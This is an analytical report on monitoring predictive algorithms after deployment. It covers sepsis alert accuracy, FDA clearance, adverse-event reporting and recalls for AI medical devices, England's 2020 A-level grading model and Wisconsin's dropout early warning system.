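In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate unless an alert prompts treatment. The model flags 60 of these 100, so its true sensitivity is 60%. It also flags 240 patients who were in no danger. Treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of the 60. The hospital therefore records 70 patients who deteriorated, of whom the model had flagged 30, so measured sensitivity is 43% (30 of 70). The measured positive predictive value is also too low, at 10% (30 of 300) rather than 20% (60 of 300), because the 30 patients whom treatment protected are counted as false alarms.

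Measured sensitivity falls as treatment saves more of the patients the model catches. If treatment saved all 60, measured sensitivity would be zero. A model that caught only 43 of the 100, and whose alerts saved nobody, would have the same measured sensitivity, 43%, as one that caught 60 and whose alerts saved 30. A hospital could not tell these two models apart from this number alone.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a harmful model can look accurate. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die whatever doctors do. If doctors withhold treatment because of the prediction and the patients die, the prediction will look correct in the records.

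Retraining then builds the error into the model. In the example, the new training data contain 300 patients with the warning signs, of whom 30 deteriorated instead of 60, so the retrained model underestimates the danger of those signs by half. If treatment had saved all 60, the model would score the signs as harmless. In either case, it gives similar patients lower scores, so fewer of them set off an alert and receive the treatment that made the signs look less dangerous.

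With sepsis, the bias can also make the model look more accurate than it is. The Sepsis-3 definition, as Wong and colleagues applied it, counts only patients for whom staff ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders and so turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. But the count still leaves out patients who went untreated because both the model and the doctors missed them, so measured sensitivity may be too high.

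### What the remedies cost

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the scores of some randomly chosen patients from staff and track what happens to those patients. No alert has changed their treatment, so their outcomes are a fair test of the scores. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) object in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that this becomes hard to justify once clinicians rely on a tool. In the example above, alerts save 30 of every 100 patients who would otherwise deteriorate. To collect the 137 true cases required in the earlier sample-size example without alerts, a hospital would have to let about 41 patients deteriorate whom an alert would have saved. Withholding scores is easier to justify before anyone knows whether the alerts help.

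A hospital can avoid the problem by testing the system silently before launch, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did. Clinicians do not see the alerts during a silent test, so the alerts cannot affect treatment, and any benefit is delayed only until the test ends. But a test before launch cannot detect later drift. Wong and colleagues could not switch off the alerts to test both versions silently, because the hospitals already depended on them for patient care.

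Another option is to track whether patients do better, rather than how accurate the model is. After the University of California, San Diego introduced a different sepsis model, COMPOSER, deaths in hospital among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%. But the study compared 705 days before the launch with 145 days after it, so other changes in care may have contributed. A finding of no effect is just as hard to interpret. Duke's early-warning score made no detectable difference to deaths or transfers to intensive care, but nurses ignored most of its alerts, so the result is weak evidence about the score's accuracy.

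Developers can also add treatment to the model as an input. This works only if treated and untreated patients with the same values for the other inputs are otherwise alike. They rarely are, because doctors tend to treat the patients who worry them most. The model may then associate treatment itself with danger, which makes the mismatch worse.

Ansari and colleagues propose to estimate how many bad outcomes the model prevented and add them back:

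true sensitivity = 1 − (bad outcomes among unflagged patients) ÷ (observed bad outcomes + prevented bad outcomes)

In the example this is 1 − 40 ÷ (70 + 30), or 60%. Nobody observes the 30 prevented outcomes, so the researchers estimate them from the effect of treatment and the change in the share of patients treated. If treatment prevents 15 bad outcomes per 100 patients treated, and the share treated rises from 10% to 30% after launch, the model prevented 0.15 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 30 bad outcomes. A hospital that wrongly believed treatment prevented only 10 per 100 would calculate 20 prevented outcomes and a sensitivity of 56%, which is still much closer to the true 60% than 43% is.

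The correction recovered the true figures in the researchers' simulations. It depends on a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, and no test can prove that the estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients. It also assumes one prediction per patient, but Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes, so hospitals cannot yet apply the correction directly to the sepsis alerts.

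### Which hospitals test on their own patients

In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, 61% of those that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to have tested their models (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). So were hospitals that built their own models, probably because building and testing models require the same skills.

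The next year's survey showed some improvement. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 66% of hospitals with predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy, 53% had done so for bias, and 53% monitored models after launch. A third of the hospitals did none of these things for most of their models.

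Testing rates differ most between hospitals that belong to a larger system and independent hospitals. In ONC's breakdown of the 2024 survey, which counts a slightly narrower set of hospitals, 76% of system members had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 62% for bias. Among independent hospitals, the shares were 41% and 31%. The accuracy gap had grown from 22 percentage points to 35 in a year. For-profit hospitals reported the most testing, at 83% for both accuracy and bias, perhaps because many belong to chains that can test a model once for all their sites.

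These figures may overstate how much testing hospitals do, because staff reported on their own institutions, only about half of the hospitals responded, and the survey did not define how thorough a test had to be. In 2024, 21% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for bias.

Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 37% did, compared with 86% of hospitals that belonged to a health system. That limits how many of independent hospitals' patients an untested model can affect. But predictive models are now routine in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 70% of hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness.

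In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI that covers monitoring and validation (HIT Consultant, 2026). Certification may encourage hospitals to test their systems, but they still need enough analysts and patients to do so. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study recorded 102 cases of sepsis between them in 24 weeks, or about two a week each. Those two hospitals can rely on results from the rest of Mass General Brigham, while an independent hospital of the same size would have to test its system on about two cases a week.

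## How the US Food and Drug Administration tests and tracks AI medical devices

A hospital with too few patients to test its own software has to rely on someone with more data. If the software counts as a medical device, that could be the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US. The FDA reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and collects reports of harm afterwards. It has authorised more than 1,600 devices with AI functions, according to a Taiwanese news report (康, 2026).

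### Clearance by comparison with an earlier product

Almost all of these devices reached the market through *510(k) clearance*. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new one less safe or effective.

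In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Of these, 668 went through 510(k) clearance. Another 20 went through De Novo review, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Three went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which the FDA usually reserves for high-risk devices.

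Comparing a new device with one already on the market, called its predicate, avoids repeated work and makes sense if there is good evidence for the predicate. But the predicate may itself have gone on sale without clinical testing, and a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace back to products without AI. Small losses can also add up. If the first program catches 90% of cases and each new one may be up to two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, the fifth successor could catch only 80%, even though no single review would have shown a drop of more than two points.

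The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device. Lin and colleagues reviewed 691 summaries and found that 323 (47%) gave no study design and 368 (53%) gave no sample size. Only 31 described the demographics of the people tested. Sixty contained a bias assessment, meaning separate results for groups such as men and women, and only 17 of those gave results by race or ethnicity. Six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three summaries reported patient outcomes such as survival.

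FDA reviewers may have seen analyses that the public summaries leave out, but a hospital choosing a product has only the summary. Many of the studies were also probably too small to reveal a problem in one group. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 people. If 10% of the people in a study that size belong to a subgroup, and a third of that subgroup has the disease, the study includes only ten people from the subgroup with the disease. In the earlier sample-size example, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% required 137 people with the disease.

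Reporting on bias has improved. Of the devices cleared in 2021 or later, 19% had a bias assessment, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. But the share with results from a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals instead of FDA summaries. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Not every device needs such a trial. Software that removes noise from a scan can reasonably go on sale after tests of image quality, but a program that decides which scans a radiologist reads first could delay some patients' diagnoses, which those tests would not reveal.

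### Updates agreed in advance

Developers often want to retrain a model after launch. A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new 510(k) application, which discourages small improvements. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to attach a *predetermined change control plan* to an application. The plan sets out the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that stays within it without another review.

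For example, a company that sells software for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. It might promise to release an update only if the software still detects at least 90% of the pneumonia cases in a fixed test set. Training the software to detect tuberculosis as well would fall outside the plan.

The FDA first considered a separate regulatory pathway for algorithms that adapt, then moved towards detailed recommendations for a product's whole life cycle, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

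A change control plan can reduce how long a hidden harm lasts, because a manufacturer that finds a fault can release a fix quickly. But if the test set contains few patients from some group, every update can pass while the device gets worse for that group. The plan also covers only changes the manufacturer makes, so it may not require a new test when the patients change but the software stays the same.

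### Decision software that escapes review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some clinical decision software out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
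- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that checks a patient's record against published guidelines and lists suitable drugs can go on sale without FDA review. The agency's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. Under the guidance as revised in January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that reads scans remains a device. The 2022 guidance also listed sepsis alarms as devices, four years after Epic released its sepsis model.

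The fourth condition relies on clinicians to catch mistakes. They may well notice a recommendation that contradicts the patient's chart, but they are unlikely to notice a hidden harm. Developers of exempt software also have no duty to report injuries to the FDA, so the agency's figures on harm and recalls exclude this software.

### What the adverse-event database contains

Once a device is on sale, the FDA's main source of information about harm is the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, or MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if the problem calls for urgent action. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too.

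Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, assessed how well this works for AI. They linked 823 devices cleared through 510(k) to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. By their count, fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. That appears to conflict with their own table, where the reports fall under 20 product codes (the FDA's categories for types of device) and the four largest codes account for 82%. Either way, the reports are heavily concentrated, with 594 of them (63%) involving either a laboratory system that identifies microbes or a blood glucose monitor.

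The number of reports is weak evidence of which devices are dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each device and so a rate can't be calculated. The two products with the most reports may have the manufacturers that are most diligent about reporting. Many of the reports about the glucose monitor described user errors, such as using an expired test strip. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

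The reports also lack details an investigator would need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% lacked the date, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional. Location is also missing from 90% of reports on medical devices in general, but it matters more for AI devices because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Without locations, an analyst cannot tell whether ten reports about a model all came from the same hospital.

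Even a report's category can be misleading. Both reports marked as deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but the evidence did not connect either death to the device. In another case, a heart test wrongly cleared a patient who later developed serious chest pain. The manufacturer filed this as an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

### Why drift does not count as a malfunction

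MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, each of which happens to a particular patient. More complete forms would help, but they would not solve the main problem, which is that drift and poor performance in a subgroup show up only across many patients.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. This is not evidence of a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, since chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 70 cases of disease. Even then, a doctor who handled one of the 70 healthy patients would not see that case as a malfunction.

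Drift, a decline in a tool's performance over time, is also hard to detect from individual cases. If a tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, it misses 30 of every 100 true cases instead of 20, but nobody can tell which ten misses are due to the drift. A doctor who notices one of them has little reason to suspect drift, because the tool has always missed some cases and the manufacturer never claimed otherwise. Even if someone found that sensitivity had fallen in one ethnic group, the FDA's MAUDE database has no category for it.

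Some failures produce no event. Doctors in a busy emergency department may stop looking at a triage tool they find unhelpful. They have no injury to report, and they are unlikely to think of an unhelpful tool as a malfunction.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA an update every quarter if they have substantially changed the training data or the conditions in which hospitals use the device. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. The FDA would then have evidence about whole populations without waiting for an injury. But a manufacturer can only report changes it knows about, and it may never hear that a hospital's patients have gradually become older.

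### Two studies of recalls

A recall is the strongest public sign that something was wrong with a device. It can mean removing the device from the market or correcting it, for example with a software fix. Two studies have matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall records: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

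| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of 182 recalls came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| Measure of weak evidence | No reported clinical validation | Missing information about clinical studies |
| Association with recall (95% interval) | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |

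The first study's total of 182 recalls counts a recall once for each device it covers, so a recall of three devices counts three times. One device can also have several recalls. The 43% is a share of these 182 recalls, not of all devices, and 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year.

Lee and colleagues put the share of early recalls among AI devices at about twice that for 510(k) devices in general, and they suspect that clearance overlooks early failures. Part of the difference may arise because many AI devices are new. A device that has been on sale for 18 months cannot yet have had a recall in its fourth year, so recalls in a young group of products look early.

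The two studies seem to disagree about the importance of clinical evidence. A hazard ratio of 1.39 means that, at any given time, devices with missing study information had a recall rate 39% higher than devices with a clinical study. But the interval runs from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, so it includes the possibility of no difference in recall rates. Ren and colleagues count this as a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. This standard is lenient because it allows up to a 20% chance that the ratio is not above 1.

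The raw numbers are closer to those in the first study. Of the 505 devices with a clinical study, 13 (2.6%) had a recall, compared with 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 7.2% of those with missing information. The gap was smaller in the statistical model, which adjusts for other differences between devices and pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect.

Adjusting for hardware is clearly right, because products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and this difference has little to do with clinical studies. But the model also adjusts for the problems reported for each device. If poor testing lets through faults that lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Devices with weak evidence are probably recalled more often, but neither study can show that better testing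 would have prevented the recalls, because manufacturers that test carefully may also build better products.

Recalls are also a poor measure of how well the AI itself works. Lin and colleagues give an example of a recall for each of 40 devices, including recalls for a cracked probe handle, a faulty tilt mechanism and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Only one example describes software with low sensitivity. Unlike a cracked handle, which a manufacturer can see, low sensitivity shows up only when somebody compares many results with the patients' true conditions.

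### Are few recalls good news?

Roughly 95% of AI devices have never had a recall. That could mean that they are safe, or that nobody has found their faults. The number of recalled devices depends on both:

recalled devices = all devices × share with a serious fault × share of those faults that lead to a recall

Recall records alone cannot show how many devices have serious faults, because the number of recalls also depends on how often a fault leads to one. For example, 45 of 900 devices would be recalled if 5% had a serious fault and all of those were recalled, or if 50% had a serious fault and one in ten of those was recalled.

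Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. Of the 77 devices with a problem in either source, 21 (27%) were recalled, compared with 22 of the 826 devices without one (2.7%). This difference is consistent with reports helping to bring about recalls, but the link is partly automatic, because a serious fault can cause both the report and the recall, and the European notices often announce the same repair as the recall.

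Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no reported problem in either source. Their manufacturers may have found the faults through their own checks. If so, MAUDE understates how many faults are detected, and some manufacturers look for faults without waiting for an injury.

Testing a sample of devices on new patients, whether or not anyone has complained, is the way to separate safe devices from unexamined ones. The Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model this way, but no such test exists for most cleared devices.

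### From a request for comment to a contract

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It recommended that manufacturers report how well a device works in different groups of patients and describe how they will monitor it after launch. Even final FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

Later that year the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, methods that are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked hospitals and companies which measures they use, where they get their data and what prompts them to investigate further. Comments were due by 1 December 2025. The agency stressed that it was not proposing any policy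 change.

In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, in which it again asked about monitoring after launch (FDA, 2026). The proposed framework would sort devices by how independently they act and how much damage a wrong output could do (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*). The FDA received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice (RAPS, *GenAI*). AI is also among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

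The FDA's most concrete step was to give ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. Hospitals that join will supply 12 months of data, and ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory, 康 reports. A public website will show the results to regulators, manufacturers and hospitals. In November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the work without giving a timetable or contract value, and he was still looking for hospitals to take part, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

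This would give the FDA the kind of data that MAUDE lacks. The ten hospitals in the earlier example, with 50 true cases a month in one subgroup between them, would collect 600 in a year, far more than the 137 they needed. For a subgroup a tenth of that size, they would collect only 60. If most of the hospitals that volunteer belong to large systems, which already do the most testing, the website will have the least data on the independent hospitals that most need help. A single year of data also can't show drift that begins after the year ends.

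ECRI has extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has received the first reports. Like MAUDE, the network depends on somebody noticing a problem.

### Existing controls or new reports

Manufacturers and hospitals gave the FDA different answers in 2025 about how to monitor AI-assisted devices. Two trade associations for device makers, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, argued that the FDA should use its existing rules, which require all manufacturers to run a quality management system that includes monitoring products after sale (RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). AdvaMed warned that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" could harm safety and innovation, according to Healthcare Dive.

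This argument has some merit, because a uniform duty to monitor would cost as much for software that sharpens images as for software that looks for strokes. The 22 recalled devices with no public reports also suggest that manufacturers find faults through their own quality systems. However, those systems depend on the information that reaches the company. Manufacturers hear about complaints and breakdowns, but they often do not learn which patients cleared by their software later turned out to be ill, because hospitals hold those records. Existing rules can therefore work well for physical defects such as a cracked handle and poorly when software becomes less sensitive.

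The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to consider new reporting categories. Manufacturers could report whether an algorithm gives stable results and how the patients it is now used on differ from those in its training data. The association also suggests requiring manufacturers to monitor their devices, with more frequent checks for riskier ones.

Hospitals also have an interest in this arrangement, since it would give most of the work to manufacturers. Hospitals and manufacturers both want the effort to depend on risk, and 24x7 reports that the AHA also advised the FDA not to create an entirely new regulatory structure. They mainly disagree about whether monitoring for drift should be compulsory. Making it compulsory for higher-risk devices seems justified, because a manufacturer that finds drift may have to pay for a recall, which gives it a reason not to look. The rule would also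 have to give manufacturers access to hospitals' outcome data, which they need to measure drift.

### Clearances that expire and hospitals that pool data

A 510(k) clearance has no expiry date. Lee and colleagues suggest *time-limited clearance*, which would lapse unless the manufacturer supplied data to confirm that the device works. A lack of complaints would no longer be enough to keep a product on sale. Recalls already deal with some faults quickly, and half of the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study were recalled within 458 days. A three-year clearance would therefore be most useful for faults that nobody reports.

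The requirement would be hardest on small companies. A firm with three hospital customers may not be able to collect enough cases in time, and those hospitals could lose a good product for lack of data. The FDA would also have to specify what counts as confirmation. If manufacturers could choose the hospitals, they would have a reason to pick the ones where the device works best. A reasonable version would apply only to devices whose errors can seriously harm patients, and would require results from hospitals the manufacturer did not choose.

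*Active surveillance* means that the regulator, or an organisation working for it, collects data regularly instead of waiting for reports. The FDA has been moving towards this since 2016, when it funded a national centre for evaluating devices, NESTcc. The centre later hired the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to help build an active surveillance programme for medical devices in general. Such a system can detect a fall in accuracy that nobody suspects, but only if hospitals record the true outcomes in a comparable way. This is hard to do. In studies of Epic's second sepsis model, the measured accuracy changed with the definition of sepsis.

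Pooling results helps when numbers are small. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes its scientists' work on *federated evaluation*, in which each hospital runs the same test on its own records and shares only the results, so patients' data stay where they are. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, plans a similar effort, a registry in which health systems would share agreed measurements, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*.

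However, a pooled figure can hide poor performance at one hospital. Suppose a tool catches 45 of 50 true cases at one hospital, 40 of 50 at a second and 15 of 25 at a third. Overall, it catches 100 of 125, or 80%, which may be what the manufacturer promised, but at the third hospital it catches only 60%. Even with 25 cases, a result that low would be unusual for a tool with a true sensitivity of 80% and would justify a closer look. A registry therefore needs to publish each hospital's results as well as the total, or at least send each hospital its own results.

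Britain has started on a much smaller scale. In 2024 its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the *AI Airlock*, in which companies test products under the agency's supervision while it works out what evidence to require. It chose five technologies for the pilot, including a system from Newton's Tree for monitoring AI tools in several hospitals at once. The MHRA can examine a handful of products far more closely than the FDA can examine 1,600, and what it learns may improve the rules for the rest. But companies apply to join the Airlock, so a manufacturer can stay out if it does not suspect a fault in its product or does not want to look for one. Officials from the two agencies discussed their plans for generative AI at a conference in October 2026 (RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*).

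## England's exam-grade algorithm and Wisconsin's dropout scores

Software for schools does not go through anything like medical device clearance. In both England and Wisconsin, the public body best placed to check the system had also built it. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, designed a statistical model in 2020 to grade pupils whose exams the government had cancelled, and abandoned it four days after the first results came out. Wisconsin's education department launched a system in 2012 to predict which pupils would not finish high school on time. Schools used it for about a decade before outsiders examined it closely.

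### Grades without exams

When Covid-19 closed schools in March 2020, ministers told Ofqual to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. In each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked the pupils. At A level, the exams that most university applicants in England take at 18, the teachers' grades would have raised the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

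Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the grades. For a class of ordinary size, its model worked out how many of each grade the school should get and then handed them out in the order of the teachers' ranking. It started from the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years, and adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams:

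predicted share = past share + m × (share expected this year − share expected in past years)

The expected shares come from national data on how pupils with particular earlier results usually perform, and m is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results were available.

Suppose 30% of a school's past biology pupils got an A or better. Nationally, 28% of pupils with the same earlier results as those past pupils would get an A or better, compared with 33% of pupils with the same earlier results as this year's class. If m is 0.8, the prediction for this year's class is 30 + 0.8 × (33 − 28) = 34%. In a class of 50, the top 17 pupils in the ranking get at least an A, whatever grades their teachers gave them. Exam boards could then shift the results slightly to keep national standards steady.

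A pupil's grade therefore depended partly on the results of earlier pupils who had taken the subject at the same school. If none of them had earned the top grade, A*, even an outstanding pupil could miss it. Ofqual (2020) had also decided that the model would not reflect improvement over time, because of the risk of unfairness, so grades at a fast-improving school still depended on its older results.

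The method works poorly for small classes. In a class of five, each pupil accounts for 20% of the grades. Ofqual concluded that no statistical model could reliably predict grades for such small groups. The model gave more weight to teachers' grades if a school had fewer than about 15 pupils in a subject, taking into account both this year's class and past classes.

Because those grades were generous, small classes did better. Among Latin pupils with earlier results on record, the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national statistical prediction. In maths, where most classes are larger, the difference was 0.4 points. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points from 2019 at independent schools, which tend to teach smaller classes, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual noted that these changes differ by type of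 school every year, but the rule on small classes probably explains part of the gap.

### What the tests could not show

In spring 2020, Ofqual and the exam boards compared 11 versions of the model by using older data to predict pupils' 2019 grades. The version they chose was among the most accurate and was easier to run across up to 157 qualifications than most of the others, some of which produced no results. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual result in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. It also analysed the 2020 grades and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social group.

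Ofqual's testing was more extensive than the testing reported in the public summaries of many medical devices in the previous section. But teachers had not ranked the 2019 pupils, so Ofqual ranked them by their exam marks. This gave the model a nearly perfect ranking that no teacher could supply in 2020, which probably inflated the accuracy figures.

A pupil can also lose a university place when a prediction is within one grade but too low. In biology, predictions were less accurate at schools with lower past results, but Ofqual did not count this as a disadvantage since the estimates were unbiased. This means that errors in each direction balanced out across the group, which does not help a pupil whose grade is too low.

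Outsiders had little chance to look for such problems in advance. In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), Ofqual told schools that it would publish the precise details of the model only on results day.

### Four days in August

A-level results came out on 13 August. The model had put 39.1% of grades below the teachers' predictions, or about 281,000 out of 718,276, and only 2.2% above them. About 25,000 grades were lower by two grades or more. National averages would not have revealed any of this, because the share of grades at A or above was 2.4 points higher than in 2019.

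Pupils could see the damage because each had a teacher's grade to compare with the official one. They all got their results on the same day, so they made hundreds of thousands of comparisons at once, and Ofqual published the number of grades the model had lowered. A rejected job applicant has no second assessment to compare, no shared results day and no published count of the people the model marked down.

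After protests, the government and Ofqual dropped the model on 17 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. GCSE results, for pupils aged about 16, came out later that week on the same basis.

Pupils could see from the comparison that the model had changed their teachers' grades, but not whether it was wrong to do so, because the exams never took place and there were no results to check against. Teachers had put 37.7% of A-level grades at A or above, compared with 27.6% under the model. Because pupils received whichever grade was higher, the final share could not be lower than the teachers' figure. This rule helped pupils whose grades the model had unfairly lowered, but it also left pupils with strict teachers competing for university places against pupils with generous ones. That unfairness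 was much harder to spot, because few people complain about a grade that is too high.

### Red, yellow and green

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimates the probability that a pupil will graduate from high school on time. It scores public school pupils in grades 5 to 8 (roughly ages 10 to 14) at the start of each school year. It uses more than 40 inputs, including the pupil's test scores, absences, disciplinary record, family income and race, and the school's size and share of pupils who are not White.

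On-time graduation is a proxy for whether a pupil needs help. It classes a pupil who takes five years instead of four as a failure and one who barely graduates after four unhappy years as a success. The outcome is also known only years after grade 8, so the grade 8 model for 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Any later change in schools would take years to affect the model.

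School staff see a coloured label for each pupil, with green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high. The department set a threshold of 0.785, with a margin of about 0.03 on either side. Pupils who score below about 0.755 get a red label, those above about 0.815 get green, and those in between get yellow. About 11% of pupils get red and 6% yellow. Counsellors use the labels mainly to decide whom to help first when a new year group enters high school. The department recommends starting with pupils labelled red but does not require it.

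The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that the current and former pupils it spoke to were surprised to learn that the system existed (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). Pupils cannot challenge a label they don't know about. Counsellors also can't easily tell whether a label was right, because a pupil labelled red who graduates four years later may have been a false alarm or may have graduated because the school stepped in.

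### Who gets the false alarms

The Markup's investigation, published in April 2023, focused on false alarms, meaning pupils who graduated on time after DEWS predicted they would not. The false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for White pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. These figures came from the department's 2021 analysis, which The Markup obtained through a public records request. The department had found the disparity about two years before the public learned of it and had not told the schools that used the labels.

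A larger study by academics with access to the state's data appears to show the opposite. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 pupils who were in grade 8 from 2013–14 onwards and whose outcomes were known. DEWS understated everyone's chances of graduating, but most of all for White pupils. Among pupils whose real graduation rate was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. A school that worked up from the lowest score would therefore reach White pupils before equally at-risk pupils from other groups.

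Both findings can be true. Suppose 940 of 1,000 White pupils and 750 of 1,000 Black pupils graduate on time, which is close to Wisconsin's actual rates. Suppose also that 60 of the White pupils get a red label and 48 of those graduate, while 400 of the Black pupils get one and 260 of those graduate. The red label is wrong for 80% of the White pupils who receive it and 65% of the Black pupils who do, so it is more reliable for Black pupils. But 5% of the White pupils who graduated had a red label (48 of 940), compared with 35% of the Black pupils who graduated (260 of 750).

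The label counts are invented, but they show why one false-alarm figure cannot settle whether the system is fair. If a red label brings extra tutoring, the main worry is that White pupils will get it ahead of others who need it more. The worry is different if the label makes teachers expect less, because many capable Black pupils are given one.

In a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin, the department defended DEWS as a way to "change course in the present" by directing support to pupils who may need it. On this view, a false alarm does little harm because it gives some help to a pupil who would have managed without it. This defence is reasonable if labels do lead to help.

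### An accurate score can be useless

Researchers check a system's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what happened. DEWS ranked pupils fairly well. Its AUC was 0.80, so four times out of five it gave a pupil who graduated on time a better score than one who did not. Nearly 97% of pupils with a green label graduated on time, compared with 83% of those with yellow and just under 70% of those with red. Most red labels were therefore false alarms, but pupils with a red label were still about ten times as likely as those with a green one not to graduate on time.

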